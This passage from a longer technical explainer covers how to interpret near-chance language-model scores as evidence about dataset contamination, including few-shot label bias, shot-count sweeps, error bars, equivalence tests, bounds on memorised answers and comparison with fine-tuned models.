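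Newer base models have the same weakness. Liu gave six of them, from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, eight examples all labeled "cat", and their accuracy on descriptions of dogs fell to between 0% and 12%. They would get descriptions of cats right almost automatically, so they would score roughly 50% to 56% on a test with equal numbers of each. That score looks like guessing, even though Pythia, Llama and Qwen3-8B had scored 90% to 100% without any examples.

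Examples drawn at random for a prompt can all have the same label. If two labels are equally common, the chance of this is one in eight with four examples and one in 128 with eight.

The effect of adding one example with the other label depends on its position. It raised accuracy on dogs from 0% to 100% when placed last, just before the test item, but had no effect when placed first. Doubling the number of "cat" examples to 16 left Pythia-1B's accuracy at 0%.

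Balancing the labels reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With balanced examples in shuffled order, Qwen3-8B got 86% of the dog descriptions right, with a spread of 7 points between runs. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 51%, with a spread of 39 points. Liu also used the logit lens, a technique that estimates a model's answer at each layer. For Llama-3.2-1B, the estimated answer in the middle layers was the right animal almost every time. By the later layers, accuracy had dropped to 49% with balanced examples, which is no better than chance, and to 0% with only "cat" examples.

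Liu's tasks were very simple and the largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the effects may be smaller for other tasks and models. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which tested few-shot prompts for detecting illicit online promotion, found that the order of examples mattered most when there were few, but that even with 32 or more, grouping them by label gave lower accuracy than mixing them. Researchers should therefore balance the labels and shuffle the order however many examples they use.

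Researchers should also measure label bias on the base model itself, because a chat model and its base version may not share the same bias. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that instruction tuning can change which label a model favours, though its results are for diffusion language models, which don't generate text strictly from left to right.

Balancing and shuffling the examples can't correct a bias that comes from the subject matter. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023) call this domain-label bias in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*. They gave GPT-J, an open base model, random words in place of a message and asked whether the text was hateful or neutral. It favored neither label when the words were random English words, but gave "hate" a probability of 95% when they were drawn at random from a dataset of tweets about hate speech.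 On datasets with a strong bias of this kind, GPT-J rarely did better than guessing, whichever examples were in the prompt.

Their remedy is to estimate the bias and divide it out. For a prompt *C*, they average the probability of each label *y* over 20 strings of random words from the dataset, which gives *P̄*(*y* | *C*). For each test item *x*, they then choose the label with the highest value of

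*P*(*y* | *x*, *C*) / *P̄*(*y* | *C*).

Suppose the averages are 95% for "hate" and 5% for "neutral", and the model gives a particular tweet 90% and 10%. Dividing the tweet's probabilities by the averages gives 0.95 and 2, so the corrected answer is "neutral". The method needs no gold labels, so anyone running the check can use it. It may not remove every bias, though. An older correction, which uses a placeholder such as "N/A" instead of words from the dataset, left a 40-point gap in Liu's cat-and-dog task.

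### What a range of shot counts can show

A sweep repeats the evaluation with different numbers of examples, such as 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, while the test items and format stay the same. *Context-Aware Prompt Tuning* (Blau, Kimhi and colleagues, 2024) includes a short sweep as a baseline for its own method. Each figure below is the average of 30 runs, using ten prompt templates with three random seeds each. SST-2 is the film-review dataset, where guessing gives about 50%, and TREC contains questions labelled by type of answer.

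| Dataset | Model | 2 examples | 4 examples | 6 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BLOOM 1.7B | 50.5% | 60.8% | 61.9% |
| SST-2 | GPT-J 6B | 50.6% | 67.5% | 77.5% |
| SST-2 | Llama 3 8B | 76.4% | 80.6% | 83.1% |
| TREC | BLOOM 1.7B | 33.5% | 33.3% | 28.5% |
| TREC | GPT-J 6B | 28.9% | 35.1% | 32.5% |
| TREC | Llama 3 8B | 35.3% | 42.5% | 40.3% |

GPT-J scored 50.6% on SST-2 with two examples, which is about chance, and 27 points higher with six. A team that tested it only with two examples might have concluded that the dataset was not in its training data, but the six-example score gives no evidence of that. Testing with a single number of examples can't show whether adding more would raise the score.

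If accuracy rises as examples are added, the low initial score was at least partly due to the prompt. The rise doesn't show that the model had seen the dataset. The largest models that Pan and colleagues tested also improved with more examples when the labels were arbitrary symbols, and the models could not have memorised which symbol went with which input.

Running the sweep with both gold and random labels helps show why accuracy rises with more examples. If both curves rise together, the examples mainly make the task clear. If only the gold-label curve keeps rising, the model is also using the correct answers in the prompt. On GSM8K, Llama's accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached 68% with gold labels, so the examples had both effects.

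The bound on inflation applies to only one prompt at a time, but the sweep lets researchers apply it to several. If the highest score on the curve is still near chance, exposure did little to raise accuracy with any of the prompts tested. Researchers have to allow for luck when they pick the highest of several scores.

A curve that stays flat near chance is stronger evidence than a single low score because it rules out the possibility that a few more examples would have been enough. But the model may still have the relevant knowledge. Fei and colleagues tested GPT-J with 0, 8 and 16 examples on three tweet datasets with strong domain-label bias. Its macro-F1, a score that gives each label equal weight, was 56.0, 50.8 and 53.7, so examples did not seem to help. After the correction for label bias, it was 65.9, 64.2 and 62.7. The curve was still flat but 9 to 13 points higher, which means the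 uncorrected scores understated what the model could do.

The model's answers may also follow a feature of the items other than the one being scored. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava et al., 2026) used political statements whose truth was unrelated to their political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was true, nearly every method that lacked gold labels for the task produced predictions that matched political leaning better than truth. A model that sorted such statements perfectly by leaning would score about 50% on truth. Researchers can check for this by comparing the model's answers with other features of the items.

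The model may also be too small to learn an unfamiliar labelling rule from a prompt, or the format may interfere at every shot count, as the choice of separator did on Banking77. Counting how often the model gives each label, correcting for bias and changing the format can test some of these explanations. None of the explanations depends on whether the dataset was in the training data.

The range of the sweep matters too. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example did almost as well as few-shot prompting with gold labels, so a sweep that started at one example could have looked flat and missed the improvement over zero-shot. A flat curve can even suggest exposure, since one kind of contamination test treats a lack of benefit from examples as a sign that the model has already seen the dataset.

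## How to tell a chance score from a slightly higher one

A score of 52% on a two-choice test could come from chance alone or from a model that does slightly better than chance. To tell which, researchers need to know how much the score could vary by chance with the choice of test items and prompt examples.

### Two sources of error

Suppose the team in the made-up case had seen its base model get 520 of the 1,000 test items right instead of 508. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The standard error is then the typical distance between the score and the accuracy the model would have on the larger set. For a share *A* of correct answers on *n* questions, it is

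SE = √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*n*).

For a score of 52% on 1,000 items, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from 48.9% to 55.1%, so it includes the chance score of 50%.

*New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. It explains that the two need different intervals. A claim about contamination concerns one particular dataset, so if the test covers all of it, there is no wider population to consider. But a guesser's score on a fixed set of questions still depends on luck. In 1,000 coin tosses, the number of heads falls between 469 and 531 about 95% of the time, so an interval of roughly three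 percentage points either side is still appropriate.

The second source of error is the draw of examples for the prompt. Different draws give different scores, for instance because one has a better mix of labels. Every test item in a run shares the same draw, so a bad draw lowers the score on many items at once. Miller's formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that errors on different questions are independent. Wang (2025) makes the same point in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* about the random seed of a training run, which also affects all the questions together.

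For the average of *r* runs on the same *n* items, the variance, which is the square of the standard error, is approximately

Var = *V*_item/*n* + *V*_run/*r*.

*V*_item measures how much the model's accuracy, averaged over runs, differs from item to item. *V*_run measures how much the whole score differs from run to run. More runs reduce only the second term. If the model's habitual answers happen to match the gold labels on slightly more than half of the items, that coincidence raises the score of every run on those items.

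Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, prove a general version of this for tests of AI agents, showing that adding tasks reduces only the errors that vary with tasks. Their data was most short of scaffolds, the software that connects a model to its tools. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the few-shot check, prompts correspond to scaffolds.

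### What more runs and more items achieve

Suppose that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. Five runs on the 1,000 items then give a standard error of √(1.6² + 4²/5), or about 2.4 points. The interval around an average of 52% widens to 47.3–56.7%. Other designs give the following results, in percentage points:

| Items | Runs | Error from items | Error from runs | Combined standard error |
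|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 4,000 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

For the last design, Miller's basic formula alone would give a standard error of half a point, when the real one is eight times larger. The resulting 95% interval would contain the model's average accuracy across prompts only about 19% of the time, compared with 53% for 1,000 items and one run. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found the same pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. Intervals that ignored choices such as prompt wording became less trustworthy as the amount of data grew.

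Some researchers make the opposite mistake of ignoring the error from the choice of questions. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work at a computer's command line, for basing its intervals only on differences between repeated runs. Repeating the same questions cannot show how much the score would change with different ones.

The 1.6 points in the table are an upper estimate of the error from items. *A*(1 − *A*) equals *V*_item only if the model answers each item the same way in every run. If some answers change, part of *A*(1 − *A*) is noise that averages out over repeated runs. In Miller's example, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Averaging four answers per question then halves the variance, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. Researchers can get the right figure by averaging each item's results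 across runs, then calculating how much those averages vary.

The run-to-run standard deviation is harder to estimate. If five runs show a standard deviation of 4 points, the true value could plausibly be between 2.4 and 11.5, assuming the scores follow a bell curve. With 20 runs, the range narrows to 3.0–5.8. Wang describes a much more precise method that uses the results on each question instead of the run averages, but it requires noise that is independent between questions, so it doesn't work when they all share a prompt. Researchers who only want an average over prompts can avoid the problem by drawing new examples for every question. The effect of the examples then varies from question to question, and Miller's formula includes it.

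How much scores vary depends on the model and the task. In Liu's animal test, one model's scores varied far more between runs than another's. In *Evaluating the fairness of task-adaptive pretraining on unlabeled test data*, Dubey (2024) trained older and smaller models on 50 or 100 labelled examples at a time and repeated each experiment with 20 to 100 different draws of the data. The results varied considerably even between two methods that shared draws. Dubey recommends that few-shot benchmarks supply several sets of training examples instead of one.

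Items can also be related, as when several questions concern the same passage. Miller treats related items as a cluster and includes the correlations within it in the standard error. In results from Anthropic models, this multiplied the standard error by 1.1 on RACE-H and 3 on DROP, which are reading tests, and by 1.9 on MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages.

### How many answers could the model have memorised?

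An interval becomes easier to interpret when it is turned into a number of memorised items. Suppose the model has memorised a share *m* of the answers and always gets those items right, and that it guesses the rest with accuracy *c*, the chance baseline. Its expected accuracy is

*A* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*c*, which rearranges to *m* = (*A* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

Replacing *A* with the upper limit of the interval, *U*, gives the largest share that is consistent with the result:

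*m*_max = (*U* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

For a score of 52% on 1,000 two-choice items, *U* is 55.1% and *m*_max is 0.051/0.5, or about a tenth. A model that had memorised 100 of the answers and guessed the rest would average 55%, and would score 52% or less about one time in 40. With the wider interval from five runs, *m*_max is 13%.

Tests with more options give tighter bounds because guessing produces fewer correct answers. A score of 27% on 1,000 four-choice items has an upper limit of 29.8%, which puts the bound at 6%. On open questions, where guessing almost never works, the bound is *U*. For the lowest of Dai and colleagues' biomedical scores, *U* was 5.2%, so the model could have known roughly one answer in 20.

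Both assumptions can fail. If the prompt brings out a memorised answer only half the time, and the model otherwise guesses, the bound doubles to about a fifth. If the prompt never brings it out, the score puts no limit on *m*. The bound also rises if the model does worse than chance on the items it hasn't memorised. If it scores 45% on those items instead of 50%, an upper limit of 55.1% would be consistent with 18% of the items being memorised. The bound covers only memorised answers, not questions the model has merely read.

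### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Researchers often test whether a score differs significantly from chance and, if it doesn't, describe it as chance. But they can miss a real difference if the benchmark has too few items. Suppose a model's true accuracy on two-choice questions is 52%. With 1,000 questions and the usual 5% significance level, researchers would detect the difference from chance only about a quarter of the time.

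The probability of detecting a real difference is the test's power. Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models, and the version for comparing one model with a fixed baseline is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*δ*²,

where *δ* is the difference to detect, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from a power of 80%. With two options, detecting 5 points takes about 785 items, 3 points about 2,180, and 1 point nearly 20,000. These figures ignore variation between runs, which makes the requirement harder to meet.

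Small tests therefore make it easy to find "chance" performance. If a model gets 31 of 50 two-choice items right, the 95% interval from Wilson's method is about 48% to 74%. That includes 50%, but it is also consistent with the model having memorised nearly half of the answers. Wilson's method works better than Miller's basic formula on small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual error bars are often far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. The problem is most obvious when a model gets 0 of 50 items right, because the basic formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain, while Wilson's upper limit is 7%.

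A strict significance level also produces more null results. *Task Contamination* includes 51 cases where the dataset came out after the model's training data was collected and the researchers could not extract examples from the model. Models beat the baseline significantly in only one of them. The study used a 99% confidence level, at which a model would need to score about 54.1% on a balanced two-choice test of 1,000 items to beat chance significantly. This is a sensible guard against false claims of ability, but in some of the other 50 cases the model could have had a small ability that the test missed.

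Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that a score is close to chance. They first set a margin, the largest difference from chance they would consider unimportant. They then assume that the true difference is at least that large unless the data rule this out. In the standard version, with a 5% error rate on each side, the score passes if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin around chance.

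The team can use the bound on memorised items to choose the margin. If it can tolerate 10% memorised answers, the margin on a two-choice test is 0.1 × (1 − 0.5), or 5 points. With only the error from items included, the 90% interval for the 52% score is 49.4–54.6%, which lies inside 45–55%, so the score passes. Adding the error from five runs widens the interval to 48.1–55.9%, and the score fails. Even if the model's true accuracy were exactly 50%, the team would need 39 runs on these 1,000 items to have an 80% chance of passing. It would need only 11 if it tested just the upper margin, which is the one that matters for memorised answers.

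The team has to fix the margin before seeing the score, since otherwise it could always choose one that was wide enough. It also helps to show that the same set-up can detect an effect when there is one. Dubey's main finding was that training on the unlabelled text of the test items raised accuracy no more than training on other text from the same source. In the 16 main configurations, the average difference ranged from −0.39 to +0.48 points. This null result is convincing because training on the other text raised accuracy by 2.2 to 6.3 points over no extra training, so the experiment could detect differences of a few points.

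### When researchers try many prompts

A team that tries many prompts and reports the best score has to account for the greater chance of getting a high score by luck. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, compare the best of *t* prompts with the best of *t* random guessers. If *F*(*k*) is the probability that one guesser gets at most *k* items right, the probability that all *t* guessers do so is *F*(*k*)ᵗ. They use this to calculate the expected best score among the guessers. On 100 two-choice items, the best of ten guessers averages 57.5%. On 1,000 items, reaching that average would take more than 10,000 guessers.

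Yauney and Mimno then tested six models of about 7 billion parameters, three of them base models, on 16 tasks with one, two or four examples in the prompt. For most tasks they tried 200 different sets of examples. The best prompt beat the ordinary chance baseline in 255 of the 288 combinations of model, task and number of examples, but in 56 of those it did not beat the best of an equal number of random guessers.

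This higher baseline helps researchers avoid claiming an ability that a model lacks, but a contamination check needs to avoid the opposite error, dismissing a real ability as luck. The baseline can lead to that error because it is calculated for independent guessers, whereas one model's answers to the same items tend to agree across prompts. Luck then raises the highest score less, so the baseline may be too high. The average over all the prompts, with its interval, avoids this problem, although a single prompt that works well may barely raise it. Researchers should report both the average and the highest score.

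### The Llama scores again

Wen and colleagues report Llama's zero-shot scores as rounded percentages without intervals. Llama scored 60% on 1,000 TruthfulQA items. If the baseline is 50%, that is more than six standard errors above chance, and a guesser would do as well less than once in a hundred million attempts. The items are not independent, because each question appears with several answers. But even if this tripled the standard error, as on DROP, the interval would be about 51% to 69%, which still excludes 50%. If the items were independent, the upper limit would be 63%, which is consistent with Llama having memorised 26% of the answers and guessed the rest. The score doesn't show that Llama had memorised any answers, because general knowledge would also raise it.

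The baseline may not be 50%, however. Wen and colleagues do not state how many of the test claims were true. If a share *p* of the items are true and the model answers "True" to a share *a* of them without regard to their content, its expected accuracy is

*c* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*).

A model that ignores the content and says "True" only 10% of the time would score 58% if 40% of the items are true. Shrivastava and colleagues describe their training sets for the same tasks as approximately balanced, which makes such a large effect less likely, but only the counts of labels and answers can show whether it occurred. Balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on true items and its accuracy on false ones, would also help because it is 50% for any model that ignores the content.

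The GSM8K score, 48% on 2,971 items, is 2.2 standard errors below 50%. A guesser would land at least that far from 50%, in either direction, about 3% of the time. Rounding matters, because the interval for a score of 48.5% would just include 50%. The interval's upper limit of 49.8% gives a negative bound on the share of memorised answers. Since a share cannot be negative, this is a sign of an error in the calculation, perhaps in the baseline, and not evidence that Llama had memorised nothing.

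Answer bias affects how much a score can vary by chance, because the test items come in pairs. Shrivastava and colleagues describe the GSM8K test set as having two solutions per problem, one right and one wrong. Wen and colleagues report an odd number of items, so this can't hold exactly, but suppose it nearly does. A model that gives both solutions the same answer gets exactly one of them right, so luck affects only the pairs where it answers "True" to one solution and "False" to the other. To score 48%, Llama must have got both items wrong in about 59 more pairs than it got both right. If it gave different answers in half of the roughly 1,485 pairs, as expected from random guessing, that shortfall is the same 2.2 standard errors. If it did so in only 200 pairs, the shortfall is more than four standard errors, and the model was almost certainly favouring wrong solutions for some systematic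 reason.

Alpaca is the only one of the three whose published score fits guessing well. The score was 50% on 933 items, with an upper limit of 53.2%, so about 6% of the answers could still have been memorised. None of these intervals includes the error from the choice of prompt, because each score comes from a single zero-shot prompt. The two teams' zero-shot scores on the blog dataset differ by 10 points, which suggests that this error could be larger than the error from the choice of items.

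### What to report

Miller recommends giving the number of questions and the standard error with every score, as well as the number of clusters where questions are related. Wang adds that developers of benchmarks should release the results for each question, ideally with several answers from each model, so that other people can separate the sources of noise. For a near-chance score used as evidence about contamination, researchers should also report:

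- the number of runs, how they drew the examples, and the score of each run;
- how many items have each gold label, how often the model gave each answer, and the baseline that follows;
- the error from items, the error from runs, and the combined interval;
- the equivalence margin, and when they chose it;
- the largest share of memorised answers consistent with the interval, and the assumptions behind it;
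- every prompt format they tried, including those that scored higher.

For the made-up case, assuming balanced labels, one could write: "Over five runs on 1,000 items, the model averaged 52.0%, against a baseline of 50%. The standard error was 2.4 points (1.6 from items and 1.8 from prompts), and the 95% interval was 47.3–56.7%. We could not show that the score was within 5 points of chance, our equivalence margin. Up to 13% of the answers could have been memorised, assuming the model reproduced every memorised answer and guessed the rest."

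## What the comparison with a fine-tuned model adds

The team in the made-up case also fine-tuned a copy of the model on 2,000 other questions from the dataset, and the copy got 85% of the test questions right. This result rules out some mundane explanations for the base model's low score, but it is consistent with several accounts of what was in the base model's training data.

### What a high score after fine-tuning establishes

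The fine-tuned copy's 85% accuracy shows that something in the questions predicts the labels. If the labels were noise, training on 2,000 of them would not have helped the copy predict the other 1,000, and its accuracy would have stayed near 50%. If errors in the two-way labels are random, at most about 15% of the labels can be wrong, because even a perfect model would match only the correct ones.

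When testing for memorisation, the fine-tuned model's high score is useful mainly as evidence that the scoring works. If a bug had shifted every label down by one row, a base model that had memorised all the published answers would score about 50%, and so would the fine-tuned model, so the high score rules out this kind of bug. It also shows that the labels can be learned, but this matters less. If the labels were random, a model could beat chance only by memorising them, and a low base score would still be informative.

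The fine-tuned copy's high score doesn't show that the base model's prompt was adequate, because fine-tuning also teaches the answer format. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that two Qwen2.5 base models did much worse on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, when prompted with the official chat template. Much of one model's apparent gain from further training only restored the score it had reached without the template. Researchers should therefore compare the fine-tuned copy's score with the base model's score under its best prompt.

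### Three ways the score can rise

Fine-tuning may teach the model a task it could not do, elicit an ability it already had, or make memorised answers usable. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce identical zero-shot scores, so they can look the same until someone trains the model.

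Fine-tuning on 2,000 questions can bring out memorised answers to 1,000 others because it makes the model more likely to respond to this kind of question with a label. If the model has a stored association between a test question and its label, that association can then affect the answer. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (Kocyigit and Yildirim, 2026) found that fine-tuning on clean data reopened a gap of up to 4 points between contaminated and clean models that had scored about the same beforehand.

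The size of the rise doesn't reveal how much each process contributed. Other combinations of scores are ambiguous too:

| Base model | Fine-tuned copy | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The copy learned the task from the training items; the base model could already do the task, but the prompt did not bring this out; or the base model had memorised answers that it could use only after fine-tuning |
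| Low | Low | The labels are noise or do not match the items; the scoring rejects correct answers; the model is too weak for the task; or the fine-tuning used too little data or an unsuitable method |
| High | High | The base model already had the ability, had practised similar tasks, or had memorised answers, and the prompt brought this out |
| High | Low | Fine-tuning damaged an ability; the training labels follow a different rule from the test labels; or fine-tuning made memorised test answers harder to retrieve |

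The dataset could have been in the training data in any of the four rows. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes a result close to the last row, which may look unlikely. Fine-tuning on the training set of MATH, the benchmark from which MATH-500 is drawn, improved predictions of the test set in models that had seen few or no copies of it and worsened them in models that had seen many.

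*Amuro & Char* (Sun and Dredze, 2024) reports examples of the first and third rows within one model. Sun and Dredze tested versions of OLMo-1B, an open base model, saved at different points in its pretraining, with four examples in each prompt. On some datasets, such as the commonsense test HellaSwag, accuracy rose during pretraining, and fine-tuning added nothing. On three others, the few-shot score stayed flat throughout, and changing the number of examples didn't help. One of these was MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Fine-tuning raised the MNLI score a great deal, and later versions scored higher after fine-tuning than earlier ones even though their few-shot scores had been the same, so pretraining had improved the model in a way the prompts did not reveal.

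The datasets with rising few-shot scores were absent from OLMo's training data, while MNLI and XSum, two of the three with flat scores, were more likely to have leaked into it. This is the opposite of what premise 2 predicts. Results from a few datasets and one small model don't show that leaked datasets generally score low, but they are a reason not to treat a flat few-shot score followed by a large gain after fine-tuning as a sign of absence.

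### Predicting which research idea worked

Wen, Si and colleagues also fine-tuned the models they asked to compare research ideas. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and tested it on 1,585 others. The training raised its accuracy from 51.9% to 77.0%, but raised that of GPT-3.5 Turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

Neither is an untuned base model. And because contradictory predictions counted as wrong, some of the gain could have come from more consistent answers.

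Wen, Si and colleagues relied on dates, rather than the low starting score, as evidence against contamination. Every test pair included at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, which they give as GPT-4.1's cutoff, while the training pairs came from before it. The models also received summaries of related papers from a search tool, which the researchers limited to papers from before the same date. The older idea in a pair might still have been in a model's original training data, but that would not have shown how the newer one compared with it.

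The researchers also tested the system on 33 pairs built from ideas that nobody had put online. It got 21 right (63.6%). These pairs are a cleaner test, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 47% to 78%, which includes both 50% and the 77.0% from the main test.

Dates can't rule out shortcuts. For example, a model might learn that the idea with the longer or more complicated description is usually better. To test this, the researchers had a language model suggest features that might separate the ideas the system preferred from those it rejected. For each of the 289 features they kept, they compared the system's accuracy on pairs where the feature favoured the better idea with its accuracy on the remaining pairs. Accuracy averaged 81.3% on the first group and 68.5% on the second. The system may therefore have relied on such features to some extent, but they can't explain most of its success.

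Wen, Si and colleagues take GPT-3.5's small gain from fine-tuning as further evidence that the dataset has no trivial shortcut. That is reasonable for a shortcut that any model could learn, though a stronger model might find a subtler one. They suspect that GPT-4.1 gained more because it is better at reasoning and was trained on more recent research than GPT-3.5, whose training data ends in September 2021. If so, fine-tuning partly helped GPT-4.1 use what it had already learned, and its low score before fine-tuning would be poor evidence of what its training data contained.

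A low score can also result from the training method. In the same study, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before predicting, using samples of its own reasoning that had led to correct predictions, and it scored only about 48%. A team that had tried only this method might have concluded that the outcomes were unpredictable.

### Base models that have practised the task

How much a model gains from fine-tuning also depends on how much it was trained on similar tasks in pretraining. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They call such pretraining "training on the test task", which, unlike contamination, does not require the test items. For example, a model pretrained on thousands of other multiple-choice questions has trained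 on the task of MMLU, even if its training data included no MMLU questions.

They compared models trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their technical reports. Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers controlled for it by fitting

*A* = *α* · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*.

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, and *r* is the chance baseline. Accuracy stays at chance until log *C* reaches the threshold *c*ₑ, then rises at a rate set by *α*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal computing power. The remaining error is *ε*.

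Newer models led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The lead shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more than newer ones, and some went from chance to well above it.

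Leaked test items could also have given the newer models a lead, so the researchers changed the format of two other benchmarks, HellaSwag and ARC, a science test. The usual versions don't list the options in the prompt, and the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant lead on these versions. When the prompt listed the options, as MMLU's does, they led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the list from MMLU made their lead there disappear. Memorised test items should also have helped on the usual versions of ARC and HellaSwag, so the likelier explanation is practice with multiple-choice questions. This explanation applies to the two groups on average and can't establish that a particular model hadn't seen a particular dataset.

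Task-relevant data can enter pretraining in several ways. According to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, the developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 included instruction data, while the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mix partly by its effect on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which selects pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. A current "base" model may therefore have trained on a good deal of task-relevant data, even though nobody has tuned it to act as an assistant.

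Every model in the older Pythia family scored at chance on MMLU, but after fine-tuning, the family's scores rose with computing power in much the same way as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. Pythia's low scores came largely from a lack of practice with the format. With that practice, a low score is harder to blame on the format, but a model can also score well on a dataset it has never seen.

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave models a different kind of practice. They trained each model on a single labelled example, then had it answer the benchmark's questions repeatedly and rewarded whichever answer it gave most often. In published results, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 points, but the gap almost vanished when all the models had this extra training. Wang and Heckel conclude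 that the base model had scored lower mostly because it was unfamiliar with the task.

Memorised answers may explain part of this. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues gave the same base model the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, it completed 54.6% of the questions word for word. MATH-500 was one of Wang and Heckel's benchmarks, so their training may have helped the model retrieve answers as well as understand the task. Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH-500 and got nearly the same accuracy on the other half, which rules out overfitting during the new training but not memorisation in pretraining. The similar pattern they saw with Llama models is better evidence for their view, because Llama 3.1 8B completed only 3.8% of the questions in Wu, Zhang and colleagues' test.

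### Memorised labels before and after fine-tuning

To measure how much memorised answers contribute, researchers need to know which test items the model saw. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, therefore pretrained their own models using BERT, an older kind of language model that learns to fill in missing words. They mixed Wikipedia text with the labelled training items and half of the labelled test items from SST-5, a set of film reviews with five possible ratings. After pretraining on this mix, they fine-tuned the model on the same training items.

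They measured memorisation before fine-tuning, by asking the model to fill in the missing label, and exploitation afterwards, by testing it on the task:

memorisation = *A*_seen − *A*_unseen before fine-tuning,

exploitation = *A*_seen − *A*_unseen after fine-tuning.

Here *A*_seen is accuracy on test items that were in the pretraining data, and *A*_unseen is accuracy on those that were not. The researchers assigned items to the two groups at random, so any difference beyond chance variation must come from exposure.

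With 200 copies of the items in a small pretraining corpus, memorisation reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. With 100 copies in a corpus ten times larger, memorisation was 15 points but exploitation was less than one, so the model had stored labels that barely helped it after fine-tuning. When the copies came in the first third of pretraining, exploitation reached 17 points and was higher than memorisation. In that case, fine-tuning revealed some retained information that the direct test had missed.

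That last result is the most troubling for the made-up team, because a low base score then puts no firm limit on how much of the copy's 85% comes from memorised answers. The team can't repeat the experiment on a finished model, since it doesn't know which items the model saw. But it could write new questions in the same way and compare the copy's scores on the old and new sets. If the two scores were about equal, memorised answers probably contributed little.

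Magar and Schwartz used small models and many more copies of the data than a typical leak would produce, so their percentages may not carry over to current models. Exploitation also varied with the random seed for fine-tuning. Two of the three seeds with the highest exploitation were among the three worst for accuracy on unseen items. Researchers should therefore fine-tune several copies of the model with different seeds.

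### Controls that make the comparison informative

The most basic control is to keep the training and test items separate. If 30% of the test items had duplicates in the training set, a fine-tuned copy that memorised those and guessed the rest would score 65% on a two-choice test without learning the task. As with prompt examples, items that share a question or a source passage should stay in the same set. Wu, Zhang and colleagues avoided this overlap by generating 1,000 random arithmetic problems for each level of difficulty and using 700 for training and 300 for testing.

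A clean split only prevents the model from learning test answers during fine-tuning. If the whole dataset leaked into pretraining, fine-tuning on the training items may help the model retrieve test answers from its pretraining. The pretraining data in Magar and Schwartz's experiment included both the training and test items.

Another control is to fine-tune a second copy on the same items after shuffling their labels. This copy sees the same questions, label words and format, but its labels are unrelated to the questions. Donoway and colleagues prove that, on average, training on random labels gives a model no information that helps it predict new ones. If the copy with correct labels scores 85% and the shuffled copy scores 51%, the gain depends on the correct labels, and familiarity with the format alone can't explain it. If the shuffled copy instead reaches 75%, the base model must already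 have had most of what it needed, which could be a general ability or memorised answers.

A low score for the shuffled copy doesn't prove that the base model had nothing for fine-tuning to bring out, because training on random labels also teaches a model to ignore the question. Short training runs reduce this problem. Researchers can also compare the shuffled copy with a copy trained on the model's own predictions. Shrivastava and colleagues found that this kind of training could recover most of the benefit of gold labels.

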